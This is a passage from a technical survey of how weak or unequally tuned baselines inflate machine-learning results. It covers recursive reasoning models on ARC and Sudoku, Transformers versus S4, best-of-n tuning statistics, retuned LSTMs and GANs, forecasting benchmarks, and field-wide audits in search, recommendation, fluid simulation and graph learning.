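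These examples account for most of the score. HRM still scored 31% when ARC Prize trained it on only the 400 evaluation tasks. The drop from 41%, which ARC Prize calls relatively small, is a quarter of the score, so training on the other 560 tasks did help. But ARC Prize is right on the broader point that HRM uses training to learn the rules of the particular tasks it will be tested on, much as an earlier system by Liao and Gu did when it scored 21% with no prior training.

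This makes the comparison with language models unequal. They receive the same example pairs in a prompt, but their parameters stay fixed during the test. HRM repeatedly adjusts its parameters to those examples, using up to 1,000 altered copies. The semi-private test took more than nine hours because it included this training. Language models can also train on the examples. *Universal Reasoning Model* (2025) cites research in which they did better on ARC-like puzzles after temporarily updating their parameters than after only reading the examples. HRM's lead of about 6 points over o3-mini-high therefore doesn't show that its architecture is better at reasoning. The language models also had an advantage, because they had learned from enormous amounts of text, while HRM started from random parameters.

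HRM's developers told ARC Prize that they used identifiers because, in earlier versions, these worked significantly better with the few examples that ARC offers, although giving the model the examples as context worked well on larger ARC-like datasets. ARC Prize did not repeat those experiments. The explanation is plausible, but it does not account for the Transformer that nearly matched HRM.

### Smaller and simpler successors

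In *Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (October 2025), Ge, Liao and Poggio removed the slow module from the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) and doubled the fast one to eight layers. The resulting model performed as well as HRM or slightly better, and it trained in 1 hour 48 minutes instead of 4 hours 21 minutes. This experiment probably used Sudoku, as their others did.

Sudoku had seemed to offer much stronger evidence for HRM. With 1,000 training puzzles, Wang, Li and colleagues' Transformer baseline solved none of the hard Sudokus in their test, while HRM solved 55%. Applying the same layers repeatedly explains much of that gap. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that Transformers that do this correct their answers steadily over 16 steps, as HRM does, while a plain Transformer makes no progress.

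Jolicoeur-Martineau's own model, the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), uses a single two-layer network to do the work of HRM's two modules. It updates a scratch state six times, then its current answer once, and runs this cycle three times. With 7 million parameters, it scored 44.6% on ARC-AGI-1 and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-2, against HRM's 40.3% and 5.0%.

TRM also has a new training procedure. Unlike HRM's, it averages the model's parameters over the course of training. HRM's procedure traces errors back through only the last run of each module, while TRM's traces them back through all seven module runs of the last cycle. Jolicoeur-Martineau measured the effects of these differences in an ablation on the hard Sudokus. The original HRM paper had no such ablation.

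| Version | Sudokus solved (%) |
|---|---|
| HRM | 55.0 |
| TRM | 87.4 |
| TRM with HRM's rule for tracing errors | 56.5 |
| TRM with one state instead of two | 71.9 |
| TRM without parameter averaging | 79.9 |
| TRM with separate fast and slow networks | 82.4 |

On Sudoku, TRM is hardly better than HRM when trained with HRM's rule. Splitting TRM's network in two, as HRM does, lowers its score by 5 points. Merging its two states into one lowers the score by 15.5 points, so keeping a working state separate from the answer has some benefit on this task.

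Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026), in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, later got a single state to work. In their model, some numbers in the state change quickly and others slowly, and the output layer reads only the slow ones. Its best checkpoint solved 92.1% of the Sudokus, against 88.3% for a TRM that they retrained and tuned. When every number changed at the same speed, the final score fell from 91.2% to 81.9%. Combining fast and slow updates, as HRM does, therefore seems to help on this task, although HRM's two modules are unnecessary.

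The same study shows how much an error in a training recipe can distort a comparison. TRM's code augmented mazes by rotating or reflecting both the maze and its solution. A maze can have several shortest paths, and the original solutions follow a rule for choosing among them. A rotated or reflected path may break that rule, so the altered mazes taught the model inconsistent answers. After Glass and colleagues corrected the paths, TRM solved 94.5% of the test mazes, up from the published 85.3%. Their own model solved 94.2%. If they had compared it with the published score, their design would have seemed to gain 8.9 points rather than nothing. On ARC-AGI-1 they did use TRM's published score, so their 5.4-point lead there may come partly from their changes to the optimizer.

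Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025) studied a released copy of TRM in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*. It solved 40.00% of the tasks by voting over 1,000 altered copies of each grid, but 29.25% with a single answer. With a blank or wrong puzzle identifier, it solved none. One recursion step gave 38.25%, and further steps raised this only to 40.50%. Most of this model's ARC score therefore does not come from long chains of refinement at test time or from an ability to infer a rule from the examples.

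Shakhvalieva, Kharchev and colleagues (2026), in *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models*, tested the hierarchy more directly by comparing shared and separate modules with the same number of parameters. Shared modules did better on mazes and ARC-AGI-1, and separate ones did slightly better on Sudoku and on Conway's Game of Life, where the model predicts how a pattern of cells evolves. Training choices had much larger effects. On the Game of Life, a model reached 63.2% on unfamiliar cases when it processed 8,192 examples at once, but 37.7% when it processed them in four smaller batches and combined the results into one update, a common way to save memory.

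They also trained a network with no recurrence, which scored 33.5% on ARC-AGI-1 against 40.3% for HRM. That would mean all the recurrence in HRM, including its hierarchy, adds 6.8 points. They say they retrained HRM, but its score matches the originally published one to the decimal, as does TRM's 44.6%, so these figures may come from the earlier papers. On Sudoku and mazes, the network without recurrence was far behind.

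Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, give another reason to doubt that HRM works like a planner directing a worker. HRM can fail on a Sudoku with a single empty cell, and its answers tend to become correct suddenly instead of improving step by step.

### Pretraining and long sequences

Research on long sequences had run into the same problem two years before HRM. The standard test was the Long Range Arena, six classification tasks whose inputs run from about 1,000 to 16,000 steps. In one of them, the model has to trace a line through an image that arrives as a list of 16,384 pixels. Transformers did badly on these tasks, and their failure was a main argument for *state-space models*, which read a sequence in order and keep a running summary:

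$$x_n = A x_{n-1} + B u_n, \qquad y_n = C x_n$$

Here $u_n$ is the input at step $n$, $x_n$ is the summary and $y_n$ is the output. By the current step, an input from $k$ steps ago has been multiplied by $A^k$. If $A$ were a single number, 0.9, an input from 1,000 steps ago would have vanished, while at 0.999 about 37% of it would remain. S4, the best-known of these models, starts training with values chosen so that the summary fades slowly. A Transformer has no comparable starting values and has to learn from the labelled examples that distant inputs matter.

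Amos, Berant and Gupta (2023), in *Never Train from Scratch*, gave it another way to learn this. Before training on the labels, they hid part of each input, such as half the pixels of an image, and trained the model to fill in the gaps. Most pretraining brings in outside data, which would make the inputs unequal. Amos and colleagues used only the task's own training set. These are average accuracies over the six tasks, in percent:

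| Model | Trained from scratch | Pretrained on the task's data |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, original size | 53.7 | 81.3 |
| Larger Transformer, newer position encoding | 74.3 | 86.2 |
| S4 | 86.1 | 86.8 |

The original Transformer trailed S4 by 32.4 points. Enlarging and updating the Transformer reduced the gap to 11.8 points, and pretraining both models reduced it to 0.5. The fair comparison is between the two pretrained models. Comparing a pretrained Transformer, which scored 86.2, with an S4 trained from scratch, which scored 86.1, would give the Transformer the same unfair advantage that new architectures often get.

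Pretraining takes extra computation, so Amos and colleagues also fixed the total number of passes over the data on two tasks and used 20 to 60% of them for pretraining. The Transformer's accuracy rose from 79.1% to more than 90% on text and from 75.0% to between 84 and 85% on images. S4 gained 1 to 2 points on text and nothing on images, where it stayed about 3 points ahead of the Transformer. The Transformer's improvement therefore didn't depend on extra computation.

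Part of S4's original advantage also came from training, specifically from the chosen starting values. On four of the tasks, S4 averaged 82.9% with those values and 74.3% with random ones. After pretraining, the version with random values reached 82.8%, so the model had learned from the data most of what the chosen values supplied.

S4 keeps some advantages. On a speech task, after pretraining, S4 scored 96.5% and the Transformer 91.5%. On the longest version of the line-tracing task, with 65,536 steps, S4 reached 87.1%, while the Transformer needed too much computation to run. Pretraining also made the Transformer slightly worse at estimating breathing rate from medical signals. For someone who cannot pretrain a model, the scores from training from scratch remain the relevant ones, and S4 is clearly ahead on those.

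## Baselines that are tuned less or are out of date

Even with the same inputs and training recipe, one network can score higher than another because its developers tried more settings. A team that has worked on a new design for months has trained many versions of it. The team often gives the baseline only a few quick runs, or none if it copies the baseline's score from an earlier paper.

### The best of many trials

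A *trial* here means one complete training run, with one choice of hyperparameters and one *random seed*, the number that determines the run's random choices. Suppose one design's validation scores average 80 over many trials, with a standard deviation of 1, and higher is better. Let $F(x)$ be the probability that a single trial scores at most $x$. Then $n$ independent trials all score at most $x$ with probability $F(x)^n$, and the expected best score is

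$$\mathbb{E}[\max(X_1,\dots,X_n)] = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\, n f(x)\, F(x)^{n-1}\, dx$$

where $f$ is the derivative of $F$. If the scores follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, this simplifies to $\mu + c_n\sigma$, as Bajgar, Kadlec and Kleindienst (2018) show in *A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance*. The constant $c_n$ depends only on the number of trials:

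| Trials | $c_n$ | Expected best score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 80.0 |
| 3 | 0.846 | 80.8 |
| 5 | 1.163 | 81.2 |
| 10 | 1.539 | 81.5 |
| 100 | 2.508 | 82.5 |

If one team runs 3 trials of this design and another runs 100, the second team's best score is 1.7 points higher on average. Each of the 103 trials is equally likely to score highest, so the second team has the highest score with probability 100/103, or 97%.

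These are validation scores, and the advantage may shrink on the test data. It carries over to new data if scores vary because some settings suit the design better, but disappears if they vary only by luck. Bajgar and colleagues account for this by multiplying $c_n\sigma$ by the correlation between validation and test scores. With a correlation of 0.5 and the same spread, the 1.7-point gap would fall to 0.8 on the test data. In some of their experiments the correlation was almost zero. A team that picks its best trial by test score keeps the whole gap.

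The spread of the scores matters as well as the number of trials. Suppose scores are normally distributed, with design A averaging 80 with a standard deviation of 1, and design B averaging 79 with a standard deviation of 2. If each design is judged by its best score, A leads on average by 1 point after one trial and by about 0.2 after three. B leads by about 0.5 after ten trials and by 1.5 after a hundred, so neither design can be called better without stating the number of trials.

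### Scores plotted against the tuning budget

Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, propose that researchers publish the whole curve. A team that has run $B$ trials with randomly chosen settings sorts the scores from lowest to highest, $v_1 \le \dots \le v_B$, and estimates the expected best of any smaller number $n$ as

$$\sum_{i=1}^{B} v_i\left[\left(\frac{i}{B}\right)^n - \left(\frac{i-1}{B}\right)^n\right]$$

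Suppose five trials score 78, 79, 80, 81 and 82. The estimated best score is 80 for one trial, 80.8 for two and 81.6 for five. The calculation needs no further training, but it assumes independent trials, so it doesn't apply to settings that a researcher adjusts by hand after seeing each result.

Dodge and colleagues ran 50 trials each of a logistic regression and a convolutional network that classified film reviews into five grades. The network's best accuracy was 40.5% and the regression's was 39.8%, so the usual table of best results would rank the network first. But with fewer than 10 trials, the regression had the higher expected score. They also compared ways of using ELMo, a pretrained model that represents each word in its context. With less than two hours of computing, older word vectors alone did best. With six hours to a day, ELMo with fixed parameters did best, and with ten days,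 continuing to train ELMo on the task did best.

Dodge and colleagues also used the curves to estimate how much tuning lay behind published scores. The paper introducing SciTail, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, compared its new model with three baselines. The simplest baseline's published score was what Dodge and colleagues would expect from 2 tuning trials, and the new model's was what they would expect from 20. With a large tuning budget, all four models scored substantially higher than published, and the best model changed with the budget. The SciTail paper didn't describe its tuning, so these estimates depend on the range of settings that Dodge and colleagues chose to search.

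If a model with a small tuning budget beats one with a large budget, the result holds, since more tuning could only help the winner. If the model with the large budget wins, the budget may be the reason. Readers can seldom tell which case they are looking at, because only 10% of the 50 papers that Dodge and colleagues sampled from a 2018 conference reported the number of trials. Even equal numbers of trials can favor a familiar model, because researchers know from experience which settings suit it and can search a better range.

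Bajgar and colleagues prefer a single number called Boo$_n$, for "best out of $n$". A team runs more than $n$ trials, ranks them by validation score, and applies the weights in the formula above to their test scores. The result estimates the test score from training $n$ models and keeping the one with the best validation score. This is closer to what a user wants to know, and teams that ran different numbers of trials can compare results at the same $n$. But a single $n$ would not show a reversal like the one between the regression and the convolutional network, so the curve is more useful when the ranking may depend on the budget. For models that are practical to train only once, Bajgar and colleagues recommend the mean or median.

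Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) proved in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* that the formula's estimates are too low on average, because it can count the same trial more than once. In the example with five scores, the average best of two different trials is 81.0, not 80.8. In one of their simulations, with 25 trials, this error caused a feedforward network to rank above a better recurrent one. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021) replied in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* that the unbiased version, which counts each trial at most once, varies more from sample to sample. When they drew 15 to 30 trials at random from 100 real ones, the unbiased version led to the wrong choice between two models more often than the original formula did.

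When $n = B$, the unbiased estimate is the highest score observed, which is what most papers report. The reply is therefore also evidence against reporting only that score. With 100 trials the estimates were nearly identical, so a team can avoid most of the problem by running many more trials than the largest budget it wants to report.

### Older language models and image generators, tuned again

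In 2017, before Transformers became standard, the usual baseline in language modelling was the LSTM, a recurrent network from 1997 with gates that control what it keeps in memory. Newer recurrent designs had beaten it by wide margins. *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (Melis, Dyer and Blunsom, 2017) compared the LSTM with two of these designs, the recurrent highway network (RHN) and NAS, which an automated search had selected from thousands of candidates.

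They gave every model the same number of parameters and tuned its learning rate, dropout rates and a few other settings with an automatic tuner, which ran until the results stopped improving. One LSTM took about 1,500 trials. The score is *perplexity*, which is lower for better models. A perplexity of 60 means that the model is as uncertain about the next word as if it had to choose among 60 equally likely words. These are test scores on the Penn Treebank, a small collection of text, for models of 24 to 28 million parameters:

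| Network | Best earlier score | After the same tuning |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 |
| RHN | 65.4 | 62.2 |
| NAS | 64.0 | 59.7 |

The LSTM went from last to first, improving by 10.7 points, against 3.2 for the RHN and 4.3 for NAS. Melis and colleagues think the RHN gained little because its developers had already tuned it heavily, which is nearly unavoidable when a team is working out a new design. The RHN's published lead also depended on the choice of baseline. It was 13.0 points over a 2014 LSTM of the same size and 3.6 points over the 2016 LSTM in the table. After equal tuning, the RHN was 3.9 points worse than the LSTM.

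The comparison wasn't perfectly equal, because Melis and colleagues tried LSTMs with one, two and four layers but only one depth for each of the other designs. That didn't decide the result, since even the worst of the three LSTMs scored 59.6. The LSTM also led on WikiText-2, which is about twice as large, with 65.9 against 69.8 for NAS and 75.6 for the RHN. Melis and colleagues' description of the three designs as closely matched is fair for predicting single characters, where the LSTM and the RHN tied, but hardly for the nearly 10-point gap between those two on WikiText-2.

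Another group independently reached the same conclusion in *Regularizing and Optimizing LSTM Language Models* (2017). They used a different optimizer and different ways of preventing overfitting, and their plain LSTM also beat the newer designs, with a perplexity of 57.3 on the Penn Treebank. Because two different training procedures led to the same conclusion, it is less likely to have come from a quirk of one tuner.

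Comparisons of image generators have been re-examined in a similar way. *Generative adversarial networks* (GANs), which diffusion models have since largely replaced, train two networks against each other, one to generate images and the other to tell them from real ones. *Are GANs Created Equal?* (Lucic, Kurach and colleagues, 2017) compared seven variants that differed in their *loss*, the quantity that training minimises. It used the same architecture and four datasets for all seven, and tuned each with a random search over 100 settings. Repeating the experiments would take nearly seven years on one graphics processor.

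Lucic and colleagues scored the images by passing real and generated ones through an image classifier and measuring how far apart the classifier's internal values were for the two sets. Most variants reached similar scores with enough tuning and restarts, and none consistently beat a version of the original 2014 GAN. A poor variant with a large budget could beat a good one with a small budget. Random search favored variants with fewer settings, which Lucic and colleagues consider fair because users would see the same advantage. Since the architecture was fixed, the study supports a conclusion about training losses but doesn't show whether some loss would do better with another network.

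A follow-up, *A Large-Scale Study on Regularization and Normalization in GANs* (2018), reported the average best score for each tuning budget, measured as the number of models trained. It computed these averages from 1,000 simulations of a user who first tries published settings and then explores new ones.

### Forecasting models with equal tuning

In the largest recent test of this kind, *There Are No Champions in Supervised Long-Term Time Series Forecasting*, Brigato, Morand and colleagues (2026) compared eight models on 14 datasets, training about 5,000 networks to find good settings. They found that slight changes to the setup or the metric undid the impression that each new model improves on the last.

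An earlier version, *There are no Champions in Long-Term Time Series Forecasting* (Brigato, Morand and colleagues, 2025), compares five leading models whose original papers had claimed large numbers of wins. TimeMixer's developers, for example, reported that with the same settings for every model, TimeMixer had the lowest squared error in 93.8% of comparisons and the lowest absolute error in all of them. Brigato and colleagues gave every model a search of 40 trials, with the look-back window among the settings, and trained the chosen version with three seeds. They then ranked the models from 1 to 5 on each dataset. The average ranks by squared error ran from 2.93 to 3.21, whereas five equally good models would all average 3.

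Small choices could still produce a winner. On six of the datasets, Brigato and colleagues averaged the errors of four models over three of the usual four horizons, leaving out a different horizon each time:

| Horizon left out | DLinear | PatchTST | TimeXer | iTransformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 0.486 | 0.438 | **0.435** | 0.437 |
| 192 | 0.462 | 0.420 | **0.417** | 0.418 |
| 336 | **0.335** | 0.357 | 0.360 | 0.371 |
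| 720 | 0.406 | 0.322 | 0.323 | **0.318** |

Three different models win, TimeXer and iTransformer by tiny margins. DLinear's larger lead looks like an accident. Judging from the averages, its error was about 0.68 at 336 steps but only 0.47 at 720 steps, even though the longer forecast should be harder. One bad result at 336 steps, perhaps from a failed search, probably kept DLinear from leading in the other rows.

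Removing a single dataset had a larger effect. Over all 14 datasets, the average error was 0.57 for iTransformer and 0.71 for TimeXer. Without MotorImagery, a set of brain recordings, the errors were 0.48 and 0.49. Similarly, the iTransformer paper averaged four related datasets into one, which raised iTransformer's share of wins from 33.3% to 71.4%.

Brigato and colleagues also built a model, iPatch, to show how easily a new model can appear to be the best. It had the best average rank of six models, 3.07 against 3.43 for the next best. But a Friedman test, which checks whether ranks differ across datasets by more than chance, found no significant difference (p = 0.95). With only 14 datasets, the test could have missed a small real advantage.

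The paper does claim that iPatch beats iTransformer, which it did on 11 of the 14 datasets, with a p-value of 0.05. This is weak evidence because the paper compares 15 pairs of models, and with that many comparisons one result at this level could easily arise by chance.

### Old recipes and copied scores

A baseline can also be weak because its score is old. For example, ResNet-50, an image network from 2015, classified about 76% of ImageNet's test images correctly with its traditional training recipe. In 2021 researchers retrained it with stronger data augmentation, a different optimizer and a much longer schedule, and it reached about 80%. A new network that scored 78% would therefore look better than ResNet-50 in older tables, even though ResNet-50 scores higher with a current recipe.

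A strong recurrent baseline can become out of date within a few years. *Circling Back to Recurrent Models of Language* (2022) reports retraining the 2019 Mogrifier LSTM with a newer setup and the same number of parameters, 24 million. On the Penn Treebank, its errors in predicting characters fell by 1 to 2%. New language models often beat old ones by similarly small margins.

Copying a baseline's score from an earlier paper saves researchers a lot of computation and avoids the risk of running someone else's model badly, but the score depends on the earlier paper's set-up. DLinear, a one-layer forecaster, shows how a poor score can spread. Its developers reported an error of 0.176 on the Weather dataset in 2022. Brigato and colleagues found four papers from 2023 and 2024 that listed it as 0.195 or 0.196. Those papers used the same standard settings for every model, including a 96-step window,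 which is too short for DLinear. A new model with an error of 0.185 would therefore look better than DLinear in those papers, despite being worse than the 2022 result. Brigato and colleagues reduced DLinear's error to 0.168 with their own tuning.

Sometimes a copied score comes from settings that suited other data. Before Melis and colleagues, researchers had generally used the settings that worked on the Penn Treebank for WikiText-2 as well. On WikiText-2, Melis and colleagues' one-layer LSTM scored 76.3 with the Penn Treebank settings and 65.9 with settings tuned on WikiText-2 (lower is better). The RHN, tuned on WikiText-2, scored 75.6, so it would have beaten the first LSTM but is almost 10 points worse than the second.

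Even the way researchers test a finished model changes its score. Melis and colleagues found that processing test text in batches of 64, as in training, made perplexity 0.3 worse than processing it one sequence at a time. Averaging many randomised predictions would have improved perplexity by about 0.4. Two papers could therefore report scores about 0.7 apart for the same trained network, and a reader comparing copied scores would attribute the gap to the architecture. The safest remedy is to rerun the baseline in the same code as the new model and check that it at least matches its published score.

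### Random seeds and starting values

Melis and colleagues also measured how much scores vary by chance. When they retrained their best models with different seeds, perplexity varied by about 0.4 on the Penn Treebank and 0.5 on WikiText-2. Repeating a run with the same seed produced almost as much variation, because a graphics processor doesn't always add numbers in the same order, so the rounding errors differ. They concluded that a gap of 1.0 was reliable for models trained in this way. The LSTM's lead over NAS on the Penn Treebank was 1.4, only slightly above that threshold.

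Many researchers use the same seed for both models in a comparison, hoping that both will start from the same parameter values. This can fail without warning. A seed fixes a sequence of random numbers, which the program uses in order as it builds a network. If one network has an extra layer near the beginning, that layer uses numbers that would have gone to the next layer, and every later layer starts from different values than the matching layer in the other network.

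In *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), an AI research system called Qiushi Engine ran the experiments. It removed some position-related terms from a small language model's attention layers to see whether this changed the benefit of training on short restatements of a text instead of exact repeats. The original and modified models used the same seed, but 53 of the 140 parameter blocks they shared had different starting values.

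At first, removing the terms appeared to change the benefit by −0.69. After the system copied the shared starting values from one network to the other, the estimated change was +0.07, with a margin of error that included zero. The apparent effect of the architecture on this benefit had come from the starting values. The smaller network still had lower scores overall.

Copying the starting values removes one difference between the networks, but a single starting point may still suit one design. Averaging over several seeds deals with both problems. It also reveals unstable models, which reporting only the best run can hide. In Brigato and colleagues' experiments on exchange rates, TimeMixer's best run had a mean squared error of 1.4, but the mean over three seeds was 33,705 because training sometimes failed to converge.

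Averaging over repeated training runs takes a lot of compute for language models. *Physics of Language Models* argues that small-scale comparisons on real text are too noisy to rank architectures. For models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, a typical size in university research, changing the seed or the order of the data shifted accuracy by 2 to 4 points, while different architectures were only 1 to 2 points apart.

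Suppose that single-run scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points and that one design is truly 1.5 points better than another. With one run of each, the difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of $1.5\sqrt{2} \approx 2.1$ points, so the worse design scores higher about 24% of the time. Averaging eight runs of each reduces that standard deviation to 0.75 points, and the worse design then scores higher only about 2% of the time, but this takes 16 training runs for a single comparison.

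The paper's solution is to train models on artificial tasks, such as following a chain of links several steps long, where the differences between designs are much larger than the noise. Some differences also appeared on real text at the small scale. Networks that keep a compressed summary of earlier text did worse than full Transformers at retrieving information from that text, as they had on the artificial tasks. The noise is therefore a strong reason to distrust a one-point lead from a single run, but a weaker reason to distrust a large gap that appears in several tests. However, a ranking on artificial tasks is useful only if it carries over to real text. The paper reports that results from larger models, with up to 8 billion parameters and 1 to 2 trillion training tokens, closely match its findings, but calls these results preliminary.

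## How common weak baselines are

The re-runs in the earlier sections don't show how often published comparisons go wrong. Researchers usually re-run a comparison because something about it looks suspicious, so a collection of re-runs has a higher proportion of failures than the literature as a whole. To estimate how common weak baselines are, researchers have to survey a whole field, with one rule for choosing papers and another for deciding when a baseline is weak, and the estimate depends heavily on both rules.

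### Search engines

For two decades, researchers have tested ways of ranking documents on Robust04, a collection from a 2004 competition. It contains 249 queries and records of which documents are relevant to each. The usual score is the mean, over all queries, of *average precision*. Precision is the fraction of documents ranked so far that are relevant, and average precision is its average over the positions of the relevant documents. If a query has two relevant documents and a program ranks them first and fourth, the precision is 1 at the first position and 0.5 at the fourth, so the average precision is 0.75.

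In *Critically Examining the "Neural Hype"* (2019), Yang, Lu and colleagues searched all papers published in 11 journals and conferences from 2005 to 2018 for results on Robust04, and added a few papers from Google Scholar. They found 109 papers with usable scores, 18 of them about neural networks. From each they took the best score of the proposed method and the score of its baseline, and compared both with two fixed reference points: the median entry in the 2004 competition, which scored 0.258, and RM3, a 2004 method that adds related words to the query, run with its default settings.

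| | All 109 papers | The 18 neural papers |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline below the median 2004 entry | 36 (33%) | 8 (44%) |
| Best result below the median 2004 entry | 25 (23%) | 4 (22%) |
| Best result below untuned RM3 | 65 (60%) | 12 (67%) |

Only six papers beat the best 2004 entry, which scored 0.333. The highest score, 0.3686, came from a non-neural method published in 2009 and had stood for a decade. Scores showed no clear upward trend over the period.

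Some of these papers were about something other than ranking documents better, such as speed, and a low baseline does little to weaken their results. The survey also covers a single collection with few training examples, so the 33% is not a rate for search research in general.

Yang and colleagues then tested whether published gains remain when the baseline is strong. One neural model, DRMM, had originally raised average precision from 0.255 to 0.279 over a plain keyword method. Adding DRMM to a well-tuned RM3 raised it from 0.303 to 0.315, about half the original gain. Four other neural models gave no significant improvement. One possible reason is that a new method and a strong baseline often use the same clues in the text, so their gains overlap. The models came from a shared software toolkit, and better implementations might have scored higher. The survey ended in early 2019, so it provides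 no evidence about the large pretrained language models since used for ranking.

### Recommender systems

Counting scores in old papers works only if many papers use the same test. Recommender systems, which suggest films or articles to users, had no common test, so Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019), in *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, re-ran the methods. They searched four conferences from 2015 to 2018 and found 18 long papers that proposed deep learning methods for recommending a short list of items. They asked the developers for any missing code or data, waited 30 days for a reply, and could reproduce seven of the 18.

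"Are We Really Making Much Progress?" (2019) compared seven neural recommendation methods with simple ones, such as recommending items similar to those a user already liked. It tried 35 settings of each simple method on each dataset. Six of the seven neural methods often lost to at least one simple method. On one dataset, recommending the most popular items to everyone beat both the neural method tested there and the personalised simple methods.

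The seventh method, Mult-VAE, was the only one of the seven neural methods that had made progress, and its progress was partial. It was 10 to 20% better than the simple methods, but its lead over SLIM, a linear model from 2011, was much smaller. On a set of Netflix ratings, Mult-VAE scored 0.376 and SLIM 0.375 on the measure both were tuned for, though Mult-VAE kept a clearer lead on another measure.

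In a longer follow-up, *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research*, Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues (2019) found that simple methods could outperform 11 of 12 reproducible neural methods.

These results don't give a failure rate for the whole field. Nobody knows how the 11 papers that the first study could not reproduce would have done. The test also slightly favored the simple methods, because each neural method had to beat the best of several. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues ran most neural methods with their developers' published settings instead of tuning them again, which is reasonable for the same data but could miss a better setting. Those advantages are too small to explain some of the gaps. In one test of article recommendations, the top 50 suggestions from a neural method called CVAE included 7.7% of a user's articles, while those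 from a simple method using the same kinds of information included 18.4%.

### Fluid simulation

Papers that claim a network is fast can have a different kind of weak baseline. Engineers simulate the flow of air and water with *partial differential equations*, which describe how quantities such as velocity change over space and time. A standard solver divides space into a grid and calculates the flow step by step. A finer grid gives a more accurate answer but takes longer. Many teams have trained neural networks to produce approximate answers faster.

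*Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024) sets two rules for a fair speed comparison between a neural network and a numerical solver. The two must have either equal accuracy or equal running time, and the solver must be efficient for the equation being solved.

Comparing a solver with itself shows why speed comparisons need equal accuracy. Suppose a team runs a solver on a grid of 256 by 256 cells and again on a grid of 64 by 64. The coarse grid has a sixteenth as many cells and usually allows time steps four times as long, so the run takes about a 64th of the time. If the two runs didn't have to be equally accurate, the team could report that the solver is 64 times faster than itself. Papers make nearly the same comparison when they time a fast, approximate network against the very accurate solver that produced its training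 data.

McGreivy and Hakim searched for papers by reading through the titles of work by researchers they knew in the area, checking every paper that cited either of two well-known ones, and following up co-authors and references. Of the 358 candidates they found, 82 compared a network's speed with a standard solver's on an equation related to fluids. In 76 of the 82, the researchers claimed that the network was faster. McGreivy and Hakim checked the main claim of each of these 76 papers, usually the speed-up in the abstract. If they were unsure about a rule, they counted it as satisfied. Sixty of the 76 papers (79%) broke at least one rule, two more probably did, and 14 had fair baselines.

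They also re-ran the comparisons from ten papers with stronger solvers. In seven of them the network lost its advantage. These are five of the ten:

| Network and problem | Published result | Against a stronger solver |
|---|---|---|
| Fourier neural operator, two-dimensional flow | 1,000 times faster | 7 times faster |
| Learned solver, two-dimensional flow | 80 times faster | Slightly slower |
| DeepONet, a substance carried along by a flow | 24 times faster | 10 times slower |
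| Physics-informed DeepONet, Burgers' equation | 1,000 times faster | 10 times slower |
| Learned solver, Poisson's equation | 12 times faster | 35 to 500 times slower |

The Fourier neural operator took 0.005 seconds, compared with 2.2 seconds for a solver on a 256 by 256 grid. McGreivy and Hakim matched the network's accuracy with a different solver on a coarser 7 by 7 grid. The network was still seven times faster, but it ran on a graphics processor while the solver ran on a laptop.

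The ten papers were mostly highly cited ones about simple problems, so seven in ten is not an estimate for other papers. The 79% figure is also not a rate for all scientific uses of neural networks. Two people made the judgments, which for the second rule depended on expert knowledge of solvers. McGreivy and Hakim asked the papers' researchers to check the verdicts. They received 15 replies, six of which disagreed, and changed six entries. Papers with fair baselines tended to report smaller gains, so a very large speed-up is a reason to suspect a weak baseline.

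#### The same rules in structural design

Yang and Wang (2026), in *How the Classical Baseline Shapes Machine-Learning Speed Claims in Topology Optimization*, adapted the two rules to programs that decide where to put material in a structure, for instance to make a bracket as stiff as possible. They randomly sampled papers from a search and could read and grade 57 of the sample. In 28 of these, the main comparison was about speed. Two language models applied the rules to the text of each paper, and a third settled their disagreements.

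By this count, 8 of the 28 papers (29%) compared designs of unequal quality. Yang and Wang counted 11 after reviewing the verdicts themselves. The two language models often disagreed on this question, so both counts are uncertain.

The models found no paper that broke the rule about efficient solvers. This is weak evidence that the papers followed it, because a paper failed only if its text contained evidence of a slow solver, and 15 of the 28 papers did not give enough detail to tell. The 29% and McGreivy and Hakim's 79% therefore measure different things, so the difference doesn't show that structural design has better baselines.

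Yang and Wang's re-runs show how much a paper's text can leave out. The network Optimize Any Topology was 134 times faster than the standard method in its published timings, and 79 times faster when Yang and Wang ran both on their own computer. The lead fell to 19 times when the standard method used an efficient solver. It was 3.5 times when they stopped the standard method as soon as its design was as good as the network's. A second network, which they had also chosen in advance, was slower than the standard method on all six test problems.

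They also tested the code of six papers from the random sample. Two speed claims held up, one shrank from thousands of times faster to 3.6 times, one reversed, and they could not compare the other two fairly. These six papers are a better guide to ordinary papers than re-runs of famous ones, but they are few and include only papers that link to public code.

### Graph learning

Graph neural networks learn from linked items, such as research papers connected by citations. *A fair comparison of graph neural networks for graph classification* (Errica et al., 2020) examined how researchers in this field compare models, and later critics cite it on the selective choice of baselines. *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (Ritzert, 2026) measured the problem across the field.

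Ritzert started from a few well-known papers and followed their references and citations in both directions. A language model then copied the results from the tables of every relevant paper, which gave 27,723 results from 885 peer-reviewed papers. He counted a result as too low if another paper had already reported a significantly better score for the same method on the same dataset.

By this standard, 16.8% of the individual results were too low, and 67.1% of the papers he analysed contained at least one such result. The second figure is much higher because one low result is enough for a paper to be counted. If each result had a 16.8% chance of being too low, independently of the others, a paper with only six results would have a 67% chance of containing at least one. A low score for one of ten baselines may not affect the ranking, so the 67.1% doesn't mean that two thirds of papers reach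 a false conclusion.

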